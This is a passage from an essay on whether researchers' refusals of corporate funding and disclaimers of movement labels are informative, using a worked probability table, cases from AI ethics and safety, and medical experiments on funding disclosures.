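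In December 2018 Ochigame urged Ito to "quit PAI, make a public statement, and form a counter alliance", but the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Leaving quietly would have made the lab just as free of the Partnership, but few people would have thought better of it. On Bourdieu's account, the public statement turns a resignation into standing among critics of the industry. But Ochigame had a practical reason for wanting publicity. He and his colleagues thought the companies were using the names of universities and civil liberties groups to make their own recommendations look respectable, and a quiet exit would do little to undo that.

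Bourdieu thinks people who refuse money can gain prestige without secretly seeking it. He compares them to a good tennis player, who moves to where the ball will land without working it out. Someone trained in a field that admires independence may refuse a grant spontaneously and benefit without having thought about it. He also thinks the rewards do some good. If a profession honours people for behaving well, more of them will, including some who care mostly about the honour.

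### When a refusal is informative

Suppose that 60 out of 100 researchers would reach the same conclusions whoever funded them, and that funding would sway the other 40. An outsider who knows nothing else about a researcher should estimate a 60 per cent chance that funding would not sway her. The table shows whether and how much her declaration of independence should change that estimate, depending on who else makes one.

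| Who declares independence | Unswayed | Swayable | Chance that a declarer is unswayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because the claim costs nothing | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 90% of the unswayed and 30% of the swayable, by refusing money | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Half of each group, because they have secure salaries and can afford to refuse | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 90% of the unswayed and 60% of the swayable, because refusing now earns respect | 54 | 24 | 69% |

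In the second row, a refusal is good evidence because unswayed researchers are three times as likely as swayable ones to refuse. If both groups refuse at the same rate, the outsider learns nothing about which group a researcher belongs to. An outsider may learn a lot about Luke Stark from his refusal of Google's money, but if a colleague accepted a grant because their lab would have closed without it, the difference between the two partly reflects their budgets.

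The last row combines the example with Bourdieu's argument. As colleagues come to admire refusals, more of the swayable researchers refuse, and each refusal becomes weaker evidence of character. This isn't necessarily bad, since 78 researchers now work without company money instead of 66.

The same numbers can mislead people about researchers who accept grants. In the second row, only 6 of the 34 who take the money (18 per cent) are unswayed, so accepting a grant looks damning. But by Google's own count, nobody before Stark had turned down one of its research grants, and when nearly everyone accepts, a researcher who does is about as likely to be swayed as the average researcher offered a grant.

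These calculations are only about what kind of person a researcher is. Refusing money also has a direct effect, because money that a researcher never receives can't sway her. The 12 swayable people in the second row who refuse company grants may do perfectly independent research on that company. Their character matters when they face some other pressure, such as a foundation with strong opinions, a hoped-for job or the need for access to a model. "I take no money from Google" is therefore more useful than "my funders don't influence me". Somebody could check the first statement, and if it is true, the researcher is free of one source of influence. The second is a prediction that swayable and unswayed researchers would make with equal confidence.

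Ochigame made a version of the weaker argument himself. He told Ito that tens of millions of dollars from nonprofit foundations and individual donors should be enough for the lab to take a bold position. Most of that money came from Hoffman and Omidyar. Omidyar also funded The Intercept, as Ochigame's article disclosed, and the site now asks readers for donations with the words "We're independent of corporate interests". An individual's fortune isn't strictly a corporate interest, so the statement doesn't rule out funding from wealthy individuals, and a reader needs to know that to judge how much weight to give it.

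Even a real refusal can be invisible to outsiders. Herzog and colleagues describe an assistant professor, based on a real case, who declined to be the ethics adviser for a project on digital surveillance because it conflicted with human rights norms. She later discovered that the applicants had named her as their adviser anyway and had won the grant. She wrote to the funding agency and got no answer. Anyone reading the application would have counted her as a supporter. Herzog and colleagues conclude that academics should agree together on which projects to refuse, so that each knows the others won't take the role instead. Such an agreement would make refusals more effective, but outsiders would learn less from them about any one person, because people would refuse in order to keep their colleagues' approval.

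False claims of independence are a bigger problem for the example because it assumes that people who say they refuse money really do. The audit of social media research found many undisclosed ties, even among authors who had declared no competing interests. Readers can't tell which declarations are accurate, so an unchecked declaration belongs nearer the first row of the table than the second.

### Disclaiming a movement

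Saying "I am not an effective altruist" does much worse on this test than refusing money, because the speaker usually gives up nothing. Suppose that 30 of 100 AI safety researchers share the movement's ideas and 70 don't. All 70 deny being effective altruists, and so do 24 of the 30, because they dislike the name or fear for their jobs. A listener who hears a denial should then raise their estimate that the speaker doesn't share the ideas from 70 per cent to 74. If political attacks persuade the remaining six to deny it too, a denial should leave the estimate at 70 per cent.

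A listener would learn far more from an admission than from a denial, because in this example only people who share the ideas ever accept the name. The attacks of 2026 made admissions riskier and therefore more credible, while giving everybody a reason to issue denials.

Outsiders also learn little about an AI ethics researcher's beliefs from her denial, but for a different reason. Hardly anyone suspects a scholar who studies biased hiring software of being a longtermist, so saying she isn't one can't change their view of her much. Her denial may show which colleagues she wants to be associated with, which is closer to Gieryn's boundary work than to evidence about her beliefs.

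People who reject a movement's label may also still give it a good deal of support. Crary points out that the investor Peter Thiel rejects the label "transhumanism" but funds many organisations that transhumanists dominate, and she says similar things are true of Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In cases like these, a list of donations is a better guide to someone's support than the label.

Researchers do sometimes lose something by distancing themselves from a movement. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, for example, said they lost friends over *Democratising Risk*, their critique of their own field. People who mainly wanted to please the field's funders would have been much less likely to publish that paper, so it is good evidence that Cremer and Kemp were willing to contradict those funders, though not that they had stopped worrying about extinction. A researcher can also make a disclaimer more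 useful, without giving anything up, by being specific. "I think AI could kill everyone, I have a grant from Coefficient Giving and I don't go to the conferences" leaves a listener with much less to guess.

### What readers do with funding information

Declarations are useful only if readers respond to them sensibly, and most of the experimental evidence on this comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, through features such as its size, length and dropout rate. They also varied whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency) or no funder.

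The physicians were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But if a drug company had paid for the trial, they rated its methods as less rigorous, trusted it less and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in government-funded trials, according to a summary by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Kesselheim and colleagues emphasised that the physicians marked down company trials regardless of their quality.

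This may not have been a mistake, since a summary can't reveal everything a sponsor might have done, such as leaving an unfavourable trial unpublished, and it is reasonable for readers to allow for that. Rating the methods themselves as worse when the description is the same is harder to defend. The journal published both views. Its editorial on the study was titled "Believe the data", while a post on its blog, NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), sided with the physicians. The post also mentions, as a weakness in the design, that participants knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying reactions to funding. Some may have shown more suspicion than they would have at work.

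Later experiments found that disclosure had less effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing that industry had funded the trial made no measurable difference to how reliable or relevant they thought the results were, although their general attitudes to the industry suggested it would. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome. Psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible, while those who took money from drug companies or met with their sales representatives found it more credible. A three-arm trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions, but it did not rule out a small one.

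Together, these experiments suggest that professional readers sometimes discount company-funded research and sometimes barely notice who funded it. Doctors have long experience of drug companies and some training in reading trials. A legislator reading her first evaluation of an AI model has no comparable experience or training, so she might ignore the funding statement or give it far too much weight.

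Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they recommended even higher figures, and the people they advised didn't lower their estimates enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt less guilty about misleading someone they had warned, or they may have expected their advice to be discounted and exaggerated to compensate.

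A researcher who has disclosed a grant from an AI company might likewise feel free to be a little kinder to it. The effect could well be smaller than in the experiment, because reviewers and rivals will read her paper, while nobody was checking the advisers' figures. A declaration of independence might also make its author less careful, if she feels she has already dealt with bias. That is speculation, since Cain and his colleagues studied people who disclosed a conflict rather than people who denied having one. Nobody seems to have run either kind of experiment with AI research.
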